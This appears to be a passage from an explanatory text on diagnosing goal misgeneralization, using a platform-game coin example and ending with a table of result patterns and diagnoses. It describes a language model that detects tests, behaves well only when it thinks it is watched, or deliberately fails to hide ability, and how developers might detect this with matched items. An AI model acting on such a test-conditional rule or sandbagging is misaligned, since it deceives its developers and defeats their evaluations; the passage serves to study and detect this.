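An agent that sees only the screen of a platform game probably can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model might. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong goal could behave well in a test, or deliberately fail it, when that serves its goal.

Such a model might follow the rule "do what the developers want if this looks like a test, and otherwise pursue the other goal". If all 40 test items look like tests, this rule makes the same predictions as the intended one, so a perfect score can't distinguish them. Like the lamp, signs of testing are then a feature that the developers have failed to separate. They can build matched items that differ only in such signs, for instance by replacing an obviously invented company with realistic records. If the model behaves differently on the two versions, they have found the condition, but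 if it behaves the same, they may have changed the wrong signs.

Deliberate failure also makes the check for skill less reliable, because a model that pretends it can't do something could look like it has capability misgeneralization. Briefly training a copy may reveal the hidden ability, but if the copy still fails, it could be either unable or unwilling.

The table gives the diagnosis that each pattern of results would support.

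| Pattern of results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The agent goes to the coin wherever it is, including when the lamp and other features are elsewhere | The intended goal, or a rule that agrees with it on all these levels |
| It goes to the right-hand end on new levels and finds unfamiliar detours, and a copy quickly learns to get the coin | A wrong goal |
| It goes to the right-hand end but pushes against a wall, and a copy quickly learns the detour | A fixed habit |
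| Errors recur on matched levels, and one rule predicts the exact wrong endpoints | A wrong rule, which may or may not amount to a goal |
| Errors recur on matched levels, and the wrong endpoints vary within a set named in advance | One stable gap |
| Errors recur wherever a level is hard, and a copy needs long training to improve | A lack of skill |
| Errors rarely recur on matched levels of equal difficulty | Slips |
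| Agents from different seeds follow different rules | A separate diagnosis for each agent |
| Two rules predict the results equally well, or the best rule fails on new levels | Undetermined |
| Every test item looks like a test, and the model could recognise this | Undetermined |
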